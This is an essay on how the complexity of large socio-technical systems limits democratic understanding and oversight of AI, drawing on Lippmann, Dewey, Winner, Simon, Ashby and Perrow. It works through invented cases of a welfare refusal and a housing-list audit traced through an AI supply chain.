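# How the complexity of large socio-technical systems limits democratic understanding and oversight of AI

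## What democratic oversight requires and how complexity threatens it

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of citizens and their institutions to learn what an AI system does, demand reasons for it, and correct or stop it. Legislators, regulators, courts, official investigators and the people affected by decisions each hold part of that power. Many public and private decisions now come from arrangements so large that no single participant can fully explain them. Political writers were asking how this affects self-government well before computers existed.

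In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing support, and the welfare office refuses her because her income is too high. Several layers of the system contributed to the refusal. The income data came from her employer, which reports her pay to the tax authority every month and in March reported eight months of back pay as one sum. A statistical model trained on old claims gave her application a high score for the likelihood that she had understated her income. The model runs on cloud computers that the office rents from another company. A software firm built the program the caseworker uses and chose the score at which a warning appears. Under office procedure, caseworkers must refuse any claim with a warning unless the applicant sends proof within fourteen days. Finally, the law that defines income does not mention back pay.

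Nobody here made an obvious mistake. The employer reported what it paid, the model scored what it received, and the caseworker followed instructions. An inspector checking each layer separately might well have passed them all, because the refusal resulted from how the layers interacted.

Technology together with the people, organisations, rules and contracts through which it produces outcomes is a socio-technical system. Complexity is the difficulty of explaining a whole that comes from having many different parts that depend on one another. Number alone does not create it. A warehouse of identical bricks has a great many parts and takes one sentence to describe. (Researchers on complex systems have tried to say how much complexity is too much, with mixed success.)

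Democratic oversight should cover the whole arrangement in which software is used, not only the software. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, treats the "AI system" as the thing to regulate and defines it as "a sociotechnical embodiment of public policy" inside a particular institution. Such a system embodies policy because whoever builds a learning tool has to decide which errors it should avoid and what to accept in exchange. A tool for selecting teachers, for instance, might keep bad hires to a minimum but turn away more good candidates. In a welfare office, the choice is how many honest applicants to refuse in order to catch one who understated her income. That is a political question, and people can understand it without reading code.

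### Complexity, secrecy and lack of training

Opacity means that people cannot see or follow how an outcome arose. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three causes. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company guards its trade secrets or an agency fears that people will game a rule once they know it. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. The third is specific to machine learning, where a model that weighs thousands of variables at once does not reason in steps that a person would recognise. Burrell's example was a network that reads handwritten digits. A human looks for loops and strokes, but the units inside the network respond to patterns that have no name. Even a trained engineer with the complete code may be unable to explain in meaningful terms why the network read a particular scrawl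 as a 3.

Each form needs a different remedy. Disclosure to the public or to a trusted auditor addresses secrecy. Education, or hiring someone who can read the material, addresses illiteracy. These remedies do little when the people who built a model cannot understand how it works. The options then are to use a simpler model or to keep such models out of certain decisions.

Burrell's category is narrower than complexity in the sense used here. She found machine learning distinctive more for the interplay of code and data than for the number of modules or the size of the engineering team. The refusal of housing support depended on a payroll report, a threshold, a deadline and a clause in a statute, each of which any patient reader could follow on its own. If the model had been a three-line formula, the office would have refused the same woman for the same reason. So complexity can lie inside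 a model or between the parts of a socio-technical system, and making the model transparent helps only with complexity inside the model.

In practice the causes overlap. The software firm may decline to reveal its threshold and add that the matter is too technical to explain. The caseworker may have had no training on what the score means. The applicant can't tell these causes apart, because she gets the same letter in every case.

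### What each overseer has to know

Ronni Lynne Rosenberg (1980) argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is judging it and by what criteria. Later discussion often loses this point. Her example was an airline reservation system, which may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but bewildering to the analysts who have to modify it. Asking whether anyone "understands" the welfare office's arrangements is therefore incomplete without specifying what they need to understand them well enough to do.

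A legislator has to know what a class of systems does. For systems that flag claims, this includes how many claims they flag, how many of those the office refuses, how many refusals are overturned on appeal, and which groups the errors affect. She also has to know whether a legal definition of income written for steady wages still works when the data arrive as monthly totals. She doesn't need to see individual claimants' files or the model's parameters.

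A court, by contrast, must find out why one outcome arose. A judge may need to know whether the claim would have succeeded if the back pay had arrived in eight instalments, whether the statute allowed the office to count it all in March, and whether the caseworker had any discretion and used it. She needs a causal account of the single case that meets the standard of proof, and a general theory of the model would be of little use to her.

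The citizen needs the least information and needs it soonest. She has to know that the office treated the March payment as ordinary monthly income, who she can dispute this with, and that she has fourteen days to do so. She could win the dispute over the back pay without learning that a model exists, but she does need to know about the model if her complaint is that no human considered her claim.

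Regulators and investigators fall in between. A regulator that supervises many offices and suppliers has to compare them and notice when one supplier's update changes results across the country. An investigator who arrives after a failure needs to know the order of events and how they were linked.

None of these people needs to know everything, which is encouraging. But their separate questions often depend on the same evidence, so a single missing record can hinder all of them. Suppose the office kept no record of which version of the model scored which claim. The court could not reconstruct the decision, the regulator could not tell whether an update caused a jump in refusals, and the legislator would receive totals that combine several different models under one name.

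### Lippmann, Dewey and Winner

Doubts about whether the public can follow modern affairs are a century old. In *The Phantom Public*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) argued that democratic theory requires voters to know what is going on, and to have an opinion worth hearing, on every question before the community, and that no voter does. He called this imaginary person the omnicompetent citizen. He did not claim to be one himself, though public business was his main interest and took up most of his time. As evidence that ordinary voters had lost heart, he cited turnout in United States presidential elections, which fell from about 81 to 52 per cent between 1896 and 1920, even as the eligible electorate trebled and reformers greatly extended direct voting. The figures are weaker evidence than he wanted, since many of the eligible voters of 1920 were women who had won the vote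 only that year.

Lippmann's argument about knowledge is stronger. He wrote that schools cannot prepare citizens for public problems because the problems change faster than teachers can grasp them. Publishing more information does not solve this either. The railways published their accounts, but only a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives read them. Lippmann strongly supported publication, but he thought it a serious misunderstanding to believe its purpose was to inform every voter.

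The distinction that mattered to Lippmann was between insiders and outsiders. An insider is in a position to understand and act, while an outsider, however able, "is trying to navigate the ship from dry land". Lippmann counted government officials as outsiders too in most of the affairs they touch. The public can only step in occasionally, during a crisis, to support one side. It can do that sensibly if it has rough signs to go by, and the best are procedural, showing whether an actor is following a settled rule or only his own will. Where no such test exists, Lippmann thought the public should stay out. He concluded that the people only support or oppose those who govern.

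This is less defeatist about AI oversight than it sounds. People who can't follow a scoring model can still see that an office gives no reasons, or applies a rule that nobody with authority adopted. But Lippmann also conceded that public opinion leaves even unaccountable power alone unless it provokes a crisis. Ten thousand wrong refusals may never look like a crisis, because each is sent separately to the person refused.

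The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which defends participatory democratic ideals against sceptics such as Lippmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy*. Dewey accepted much of the sceptics' diagnosis. He defined a public as everyone indirectly affected by other people's dealings, where the effects are serious enough that somebody ought to look after them. He argued that industry had made these effects so numerous and entangled that the people who suffered them could no longer trace the causes or recognise one another as a group.

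Dewey did not accept that the remedy was to leave matters to experts. His criticism extended beyond Lippmann, whose book expresses no great faith in officials. He argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve. The wearer knows where a shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend it. Dewey wanted experts to find facts and make them known, but not to frame policy. Most citizens would need to judge what the findings meant for their common concerns, without having to carry out the investigations themselves. He thought nobody could yet say how well they might do this, because secrecy and propaganda had denied them the information. He also held that a society stores intelligence in its tools and common vocabulary, so a mechanic in the 1920s could talk of ohms and amperes, which Newton could not. He thought democracy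 needed better methods of inquiry, debate and persuasion, rooted in local communities.

Lippmann and Dewey disagreed less about how much citizens knew than about whether their ignorance was permanent. Lippmann thought it followed from their position as outsiders. Dewey thought publicity and education could change it, which in Burrell's terms amounts to assuming that most opacity comes from secrecy or lack of training. Overcoming that ignorance has become harder in one respect. As the Knight Institute observes, AI systems can shape the preferences that citizens bring to politics, and software that selects people's news affects whether they see the facts that Dewey wanted experts to publish.

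Both also assumed that somebody close to the matter understands it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, attacked that assumption in "Complexity and the Limits of Human Understanding", the second chapter of La Porte's *Organized Social Complexity* (1975). Contributors to that collection held that social complexity had outgrown the accepted concepts for describing it. Winner returned to the argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), starting from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that people know most surely the things they have put together themselves. Winner thought this untrue of anything that millions of people had built in pieces over many years. He argued that as total knowledge grows, each person's share of it shrinks, so what he called relative ignorance grows too. The writer Arthur Koestler had scolded modern man as an "urban barbarian" who declines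 to learn how his taps and switches work. Winner answered that even people willing to learn how such things work could learn only a small part of it.

He distinguished manifest social complexity from concealed electronic complexity. Manifest social complexity is the mass of specialised activities whose connections no one understands as a whole any longer. Concealed electronic complexity arises when machines take over business that people used to conduct face to face or on paper. The connections remain, but no person attends to them at each step, so anyone who inquires has nobody to ask. In the hypothetical welfare office, a clerk reading payslips might once have recognised back pay immediately.

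Winner took up several objections. One was that access is enough, since nobody needs to understand electricity to run a kitchen appliance. He replied that this describes a consumer, who uses what arrives and has no say in its design. Another was that new intellectual tools, among them systems theory and artificial intelligence, would restore an understanding of the whole. He found none that did. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded general systems theory, had promoted it as a way to reunite the sciences, but by his own account it had become another academic specialty.

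The objection most relevant to oversight came from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that nobody needs to understand the whole system if changes come in small steps and every important interest has its own watchdog. This is close to saying that legislators, courts and citizens can each focus on their own question. Winner asked what guarantees that the separate adjustments add up to something good, and whether they still do when change is fast. In his view, the arrangement seems to work until something goes badly wrong, and then "one scarcely knows where to begin". He concluded that active citizenship gives way to "haphazard monitoring" and that the idea of an informed people choosing its own ends is "a pathetic fantasy".

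One of Winner's own examples does not fit that verdict well. In 1966 the American military was bombing North Vietnam and tallying the bridges, roads and railway tracks it destroyed, but its intelligence assessments did not connect the tallies to the enemy's ability to go on fighting. As Winner says, a vast organisation was failing to perceive what it was doing. Yet after months of study, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's capacity to support the war in the South. They had access, time and a definite question, and could learn this without understanding the whole war. But oversight also requires correcting mistakes, and discovering them does not ensure this. Winner could fairly point out that the same analysts recommended a high-technology barrier across the border zone while expecting the North Vietnamese to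 overcome it eventually.

### Obstacle or excuse

A rough test can show whether complexity itself defeats oversight or is only an excuse. If an overseer with every relevant document, competent staff and a reasonable amount of time still could not answer the question her office requires her to answer, complexity is the cause. Otherwise, the cause is secrecy, missing skills, missing money or lost records. The woman in the invented case needed one sentence about how the office counts back pay, and the system's six layers did not make that sentence hard to write.

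Winner gives an example from the energy shortages of the 1970s. Outsiders could see that there was a shortage, but they were seldom equipped to ask what kind it was or what alternatives existed. By his description, the suppliers could have a virtual monopoly on the information, which was a more immediate difficulty than the complexity of energy supply.

The test gives no clear result when someone chose the complexity or let it build up. Rosenberg was already describing computer systems that had grown piece by piece and had no real author, whose users had to either redo the machine's work or trust its output. A welfare office that buys parts from four suppliers and logs none of their updates will make decisions that no court can reconstruct, whatever documents the judge orders it to produce. The complexity is then a real obstacle, but it is also an excuse, because the office could have kept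 the log.

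## Judging how hard a system is to understand

A welfare office that keeps no record of its suppliers' updates can look orderly from outside. An overseer has to examine how the office's parts fit together to tell in advance whether anyone will be able to explain its decisions. Researchers in several fields have proposed properties to check, the simplest of which can be checked by counting.

The political scientist Todd La Porte offered a definition of this kind in the 1975 collection that included Winner's chapter. He defined the complexity of an organised social system by how many parts it has, how much they differ, and how much they depend on one another. If any of these increases while the others stay the same, the system becomes more complex.

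A town's parking meters show the difference between number, variety and interdependence. If the town has three hundred identical meters, a technician who understands one understands them all. If it buys them from five makers, she needs five manuals. If it then sets each meter's price according to demand in the neighbouring streets, she can no longer explain one meter's price without looking at the others.

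The definition gives no way to weigh the three quantities against each other, so it cannot rank two thousand identical meters against a dozen different machines that all feed one another. The number of parts also depends on what the overseer counts as one part, which varies with who is asking and why, as Rosenberg argued about comprehensibility. A judge treats the income database as one part, while the engineer who maintains it sees several hundred tables.

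### Modules and the links between them

Scientists often treat very complicated things as single parts. For some purposes, an astronomer can treat a whole star this way. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) argued that this is justified because many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning their parts interact strongly within modules and only weakly between them.

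His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his illustrative figures, heat passes at a rate of 100 between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, but only 1 or 2 through the wall of a room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room will even out in a few hours, but the rooms may differ from one another for days. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

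Simon concluded that, in general, each module behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. A room's temperature, for example, eventually depends on how warm the next room is, but hardly at all on which desk the heat came from. A system with both properties would be easier to oversee, because an overseer could inspect each module separately and watch a few summary figures for the rest.

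Dividing a system into modules can reduce the number of relationships an overseer has to examine. In a system of twenty parts where any part may affect any other, there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If the parts form four modules of five, and the modules interact only as wholes, there are 10 pairs within each module, or 40 in total, and 6 pairs of modules. The overseer then has 46 relationships to examine, about a quarter of the original number.

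Suppose, though, that a programmer once let a part in one module read a file belonging to a part in another. If the programmer had recorded this link, the overseer would have 47 relationships to check. Without the record, the link could be between any of the 150 pairs of parts in different modules. The overseer must check all of these as well as the 40 pairs inside the modules, which brings the total back to 190. Even if the symptoms point to two particular modules, there are still 25 pairs to search. A single undocumented link can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a modular design, at least for someone who needs to be certain.

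Another of Simon's examples shows how records help an investigator. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a thief working blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average to open it. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500. A log entry at each handover helps an investigator in the same way as the click. If the welfare office records the income figure when the employer sends it, when the tax database stores it and when the model receives it, she can test each step separately, rather than testing combinations as she would have to if the office kept only the final refusal.

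Links across modules can matter a great deal. In August 2019 a lightning strike triggered a power cut in the United Kingdom that disconnected more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. According to Judge and Elahi's *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, a review of how regulators cope with interconnected systems, the transmission network responded as its engineers intended, and most sectors other than rail recovered quickly. But the outage tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, and half of them would not restart until a technician arrived. The railway cancelled 371 services and evacuated 23 trains, and major London stations closed for several hours on a Friday evening. Anyone who inspected the grid and the railway as separate modules could easily have missed how those trains react when the supply fails, even if an engineer had written it down.

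Simon expected modules nearly everywhere because they make things quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only a few parts' work, while the other loses the whole unfinished watch when interrupted. If each part carries a one in a hundred chance of interruption, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long. This explains why builders like modules, but it does not guarantee that the modules stay separate, since someone in a hurry may later connect two of them for convenience.

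Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher of complexity, called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" in his introduction to a reprint of the article. He argued that connections across modules are nonlinear, so a small cause may have a large effect that nobody can predict in any general way. Simon himself had noted exceptions. Consumers, for example, are linked strongly to most parts of an economy, so an analyst can't treat them as a separate module and ignore them. He also acknowledged that an organisation's formal hierarchy exists only on paper, although he thought most of the informal channels still connected each person to only a few others. An overseer should expect the system's owner to demonstrate near-decomposability, preferably by showing what happens elsewhere when one module fails.

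### Having enough responses

Correcting a fault takes more than knowing where the links are. W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. His larger aim was to find out how doctors might restore normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity".

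Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, chooses a row. The other player, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. The regulator's goal is to get the same good outcome every time. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

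Under these rules, a regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances is left with at least four outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in each response's column, so the regulator can obtain it against at most three disturbances. Covering all twelve disturbances therefore takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, of which perhaps only one is acceptable. Four is only a minimum, and a less favourable table may leave more. Six responses would lower the minimum to two, and the regulator would need twelve to hold every disturbance to the same outcome.

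Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits (logarithms to base 2), the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. He also showed that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send sixty two-bit letters a minute for eight hours a day. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the divisions' variety totals ten million, so he cannot fully counter them, however clever he is. A regulator who hears from a thousand offices through one quarterly form has a similar difficulty.

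A controller does not always need at least as much variety as whatever it controls, though people often restate the law that way. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that this stronger version leaves out buffering. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet usually finds food and escapes poison. Ashby had allowed for buffering, as when a tortoise's shell deals with bites, blows and falls without distinguishing between them. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log *k*, so with *k* = 2 the twelve disturbances and three responses leave two outcomes instead of four.

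Ashby's law is only an analogy when applied to an institution. He said the law concerns how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table and owes nothing to experiment. Nobody has such a table for a welfare ministry. There is no complete list of the disturbances the ministry faces, its officials often act before they know which one has occurred, and a count of outcomes gives a trivial delay the same weight as an eviction. Ashby also treated the table as given, "the hard external world", but a legislature can change it, for instance by forbidding automatic refusals. He once applied the law to politics and concluded that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to exactly one man-power. He added that the conclusion's chief virtue for now was being exact, and that its truth would have to be tested in the future.

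A practical question is whether an overseer could respond to the kinds of failure she already knows about. She can list them and write beside each what she could do. If her only options for every one are a warning letter and a complete shutdown, she probably lacks a usable response to most of them.

### Failures that combine

In Ashby's game, the regulator always gets a turn between the disturbance and the outcome. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems in which the people in charge may not get a chance to act, or may not understand the situation when they do. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led him to develop his theory of normal accidents, which he set out in a 1984 book.

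Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. This complexity grows when parts sit close together, when one component serves several purposes, when processes feed back into themselves, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. Linear systems, such as assembly lines, are the opposite. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on one another so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Its processes cannot be delayed, their steps must happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack or room for substitutes.

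*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, uses examples to show that complexity and tight coupling vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so its failure may be impossible to stop, but everyone can see what broke. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's chart of industries puts welfare agencies near universities, which makes sense for an office where clerks could set aside a puzzling file and ask a colleague.

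At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced instrument readings that were misleading even though they were correct. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed. Checking parts in pairs might not have uncovered such a combination, and checking them in fours is a much larger task, since twenty parts form 190 pairs but 4,845 groups of four.

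Perrow held that accidents of this kind are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every component, procedure and operator can fail, so small failures will keep occurring. Some will eventually combine in ways no designer foresaw and get past the safeguards. Tight coupling then spreads the damage while the operators are still puzzled. Adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, although they may be very rare. He concluded that society should abandon, sharply scale back or redesign systems whose worst case is catastrophic.

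He also described a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, since only people at the top see the whole system and the response has to be immediate, but interactive complexity favours the people on the spot, since they are the ones who can make sense of small, unusual failures. An organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at once. An overseer meets the same problem when she asks for one accountable official, because that official may be furthest from the evidence.

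Perrow classed few disasters as "normal accidents". He considered the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters avoidable, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes. Far more accidents come from the preventable failure of a single component than from strange combinations of failures. A company that blames complexity for an accident therefore cannot simply cite Perrow and must show that the failures combined in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen.

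### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley, including La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts, noticed that some organisations doing hazardous work performed much better than such theories would suggest. They studied American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added a nuclear power plant. Over three years, team members went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time, watching and learning jobs in different parts of the ship. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) ranked flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity the team had studied, in the least stable environment.

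Rochlin and colleagues' findings bear on whether anyone has to understand a whole system. The researchers report that the work on a modern aircraft carrier is so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and sequence of every task. The crew divides the work into smaller, more uniform units and keeps them in contact. The ship has a steep military hierarchy on paper, and the researchers expected salutes and formal orders, but they were surprised to find it adaptable and flexible in its daily work. An inspector who relied on the organisation chart would have misunderstood how the ship stayed safe.

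La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The members can hold this knowledge collectively even if no single member has all of it. An overseer who can question many people is therefore better placed to understand the organisation than one who can question only the captain.

Scott Sagan, who studied the safety of American nuclear weapons, presented the two schools as rivals in 1993, one pessimistic and the other optimistic. La Porte disagreed and described his group's work as a continuation of Perrow's. Rochlin and colleagues had already accepted that the expectation of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory.

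The best way to test the two views against each other would be to classify systems by complexity and coupling first, then compare their accident rates over a common period of operation. Neither side did this. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that the Berkeley group deliberately chose organisations it already believed to be highly reliable and never meant to draw a large sample. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event. Perrow also accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units the group had studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to.

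Sagan's own study came closest to testing the theories. He examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability view inadequate. Rival groups had protected their interests, training had been ineffective, and the organisations had often failed to learn from their accidents. A defender of that view could still answer that no weapon had detonated by accident. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because an accident that is inevitable but very rare is compatible with decades of safe operation.

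A more damaging objection to the Berkeley studies is that their cases may not belong in Perrow's dangerous category. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Similarly, an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. On this reading, the successes support Perrow's advice to loosen coupling. But the Berkeley team considered carrier operations its most extreme case, while Dulac and colleagues consider them relatively simple and loosely coupled. This disagreement shows that experts have no agreed measure of coupling.

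Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of Perrow's pessimism. They accept that redundancy can backfire, as it did in 1966 when a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But they regard redundancy as one of the least effective ways to make a system safe. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or simplify the system, and they can protect people without foreseeing every cause of an accident, as they do when they equip ships with lifeboats.

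The Berkeley studies show that people can run some very demanding operations safely without any one of them understanding the whole, but not that this would work where the technology itself remains poorly understood. Perrow's argument still holds for such technology, although his evidence did not justify the word "unavoidable".

### One model, one service, many agents

A welfare office's scoring model, examined alone, is hard to understand by some measures and easier by others. A large neural network may contain millions of adjustable numbers, nearly all of the same kind and heavily dependent on one another, so it rates high on La Porte's number and interdependence and low on his variety. An inspector looking inside for Simon's modules may find none that correspond to anything she can name, which was Burrell's difficulty with the digit reader. From outside, however, a model whose owner has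 stopped changing it is a single part with known inputs. She can submit the same claim twice, once with the back pay as one sum and once as eight instalments, and compare the scores. She has few possible responses, such as retraining or withdrawing the model or moving its threshold, but she has time, because a score harms nobody until somebody acts on it.

An inspector would list far fewer parts for the service built on that model, but the parts are as different as a payroll feed and a statute, and they belong to different owners. Judge and Elahi mention operators who, by adopting AI, in effect hand over data and control of their infrastructure to outside systems they cannot influence. For such a service, near-decomposability depends mostly on whether each supplier announces its changes. If the tax authority changes how it dates payments and tells only the database team, the model's scores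 shift for reasons nobody in the welfare office can see.

Automation has also tightened the coupling, leaving less time to catch an error before it does harm. When clerks read payslips, they could set a strange figure aside. Now the application is refused after a fixed limit of fourteen days, and the applicant may be harmed before she has found the right document. Ashby's arithmetic is useful here partly because it fails. If eight kinds of income error each needed a separate correction and the caseworker could only refuse or approve, at least four outcomes would remain. But a telephone call to the applicant might resolve most of the eight, because she can explain what happened. Ashby's basic table does not allow a single response to work against so many kinds of error.

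Many interacting AI agents are harder to assess. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, such as filing a form or answering a message. Claimants might use agents to apply and appeal, employers might use them to correct payroll errors, and the office might use them to check both. A hundred agents form 4,950 possible pairs. If they worked in four groups of 25 that interacted only as whole groups, there would be 1,206 relationships to examine. But agents that can contact any other agent form links as they run. No diagram drawn beforehand will show those links, so the overseer depends on a log of who sent what to whom.

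If most of the hundred agents run on the same underlying model, La Porte's variety is low, which in one sense makes them easier to understand, but a fault in that model affects all the agents that use it at once. Perrow listed such common connections among the marks of a complex system, and the shared model is tied to nearly everything, as consumers are in Simon's economy. An inspector who counted a hundred separate agents would miss the shared model, even though it matters more than any other part.

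Agents that learn or adjust to one another also add to the disturbances an overseer must handle while she is still preparing her responses. They may then act too fast for her to use any of those responses, as automated traders did in the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. But a group of agents is not inherently unmanageable. The same hundred agents would be much easier to follow and to stop if each had to pass its requests through one logged channel and a refusal took effect only after a day.

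### A short checklist

An overseer can put these questions to whoever runs the system and ask to see the evidence behind each answer:

1. What are the parts, how many different kinds are there, and who owns each one?
2. Which parts depend on which others, and do several depend on the same supplier, database or model?
3. When one module changes or fails, what happens in the others, and has anyone tested this?
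4. What does the system record at each handover, and for how long?
5. For each known kind of failure, what can the overseer do, and will she hear of it soon enough to do it?
6. How much time passes between a fault and the harm it causes, and who can halt the process in that time?
7. Have small faults ever combined in a way that surprised the people in charge?

The seven answers cannot be combined into a single score, because nobody has found a formula for weighing the number of parts against the length of a delay. A system with forty parts and a day's delay may be safer to rely on than one with six parts and no delay. Good answers also do not show that the system's purpose is fair or that its owner is telling the truth. Not every overseer needs all seven answers. A judge deciding one case, for example, may need only the records from each handover.

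The most serious weakness is in the second question, because people can list only the links they know about. Suppose the caseworkers find the official screen too slow and copy income figures into their own spreadsheet, which they correct by hand. The office's documents could all be accurate and complete as far as its managers know, and the spreadsheet would still appear in none of them. An inspector would probably have to sit beside a caseworker for a few days to find it, much as the Berkeley researchers observed work aboard the carriers.

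## Finding the organisations behind an AI-assisted decision

Many of the parts that shape a public decision belong to other organisations. Watching a caseworker for a few days won't reveal a company three contracts away, though it may reveal a private spreadsheet. The organisations involved form an AI supply chain, the network that supplies the data, chips, computing, models and applications behind an AI service. Upstream organisations are closer to the suppliers of inputs, and downstream organisations are closer to the users and the people affected.

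An investigator can trace the chain behind a decision in five steps:

1. Name the outcome she wants to explain.
2. List the components that could have changed it.
3. Ask each party who supplies its components.
4. Record what each party can see and what it can change.
5. Mark where the trail ends, and why.

### One place on a housing list

In an invented example, a council in the European Union ranks applications for social housing with a tool bought from a supplier. A father of two falls from 64th on the list on 1 March to 212th on 1 June, although his circumstances have not changed. He complains, and the council asks its internal auditor to find out why he fell.

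She starts with the outcome and writes down that this application fell 148 places between two dates. A dated change in a single case gives her two sets of figures to compare, whereas asking how the council uses AI would probably have got her general publicity material.

Applicants receive points for overcrowding, time on the list and medical need. The father's points for overcrowding and waiting have barely changed, but his medical points have dropped from 31 to 12. Housing officers used to read doctors' letters and award the medical points. Now the tool sends every letter to a language model each month, with instructions for scoring it. The auditor's list therefore includes the letter, the instructions, the model and the formula that adds up the points. She leaves out the software that measures overcrowding and the firm that supplies the data centre's electricity. *Understanding accountability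 in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recommends a similar distinction between the parts of a chain that are key to its outcome and those that could be replaced without affecting it.

The council's only contract is with an integrator, a firm that fits bought software into a customer's existing records. The integrator names the tool's vendor, which rents a model through a cloud provider and names the model's developer. The auditor can check part of this, because EU data protection law requires companies that handle personal data for the council to get the council's authorisation before subcontracting that work. The resulting list includes the cloud provider but not the data labeller, because the labeller's staff rated example answers during the model's training and never received the father's letter. The model developer will say only that it used "specialist partners".

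She then records what each organisation can see and change:

| Organisation | What it supplies | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Housing rules and the final decision | Applications and the ranked list | The rules, and whether to use the tool |
| Integrator | The connection to the council's records | Data passing between the records and the tool | Which records the tool receives |
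| Application vendor | The tool, its formula and the scoring instructions | Letters, scores and the model version | The formula, the instructions and the choice of model |
| Cloud provider | Computers and access to the model | Which versions customers are using | When it withdraws an old version |
| Model developer | The model | Its own training and test results | How it trains the next version |
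| Data labeller | Ratings of example answers | The examples and the rating guidelines | Who does the rating, and how carefully |

The auditor finds much of the explanation in the vendor's log. On 14 April the cloud provider withdrew the version of the model that the tool had been using, and the tool switched to its successor. She can't run the old version again, but she has the scores that the same 300 letters received in March and in June. Most scores hardly changed, but the 40 letters that describe symptoms without naming a diagnosis lost 17 points on average. The father's doctor had written a letter of this kind. It described a child who struggled to breathe at night in a damp bedroom, but never used the word "asthma".

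She has more trouble finding out why the new version treats such letters differently. The vendor doesn't know, the cloud provider refers her to the developer, and the developer declines to discuss its training. She records where her search ended as "developer, refused". That is more useful than "unknown", because a better contract might overcome a refusal but could not recover a record that nobody kept.

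*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using AI may not know about risks that arose upstream. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they created a risk, or the risk may come from the way their technologies interact. The auditor has encountered all three. In the third case, a model had become more cautious about undiagnosed symptoms, and a formula turned that caution into a lower place on a housing list.

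She still has enough information to correct the outcome without finding the data labeller. Housing officers can read the 40 letters themselves, and the council can require the vendor to test any new version before it goes into use.

### Many hands

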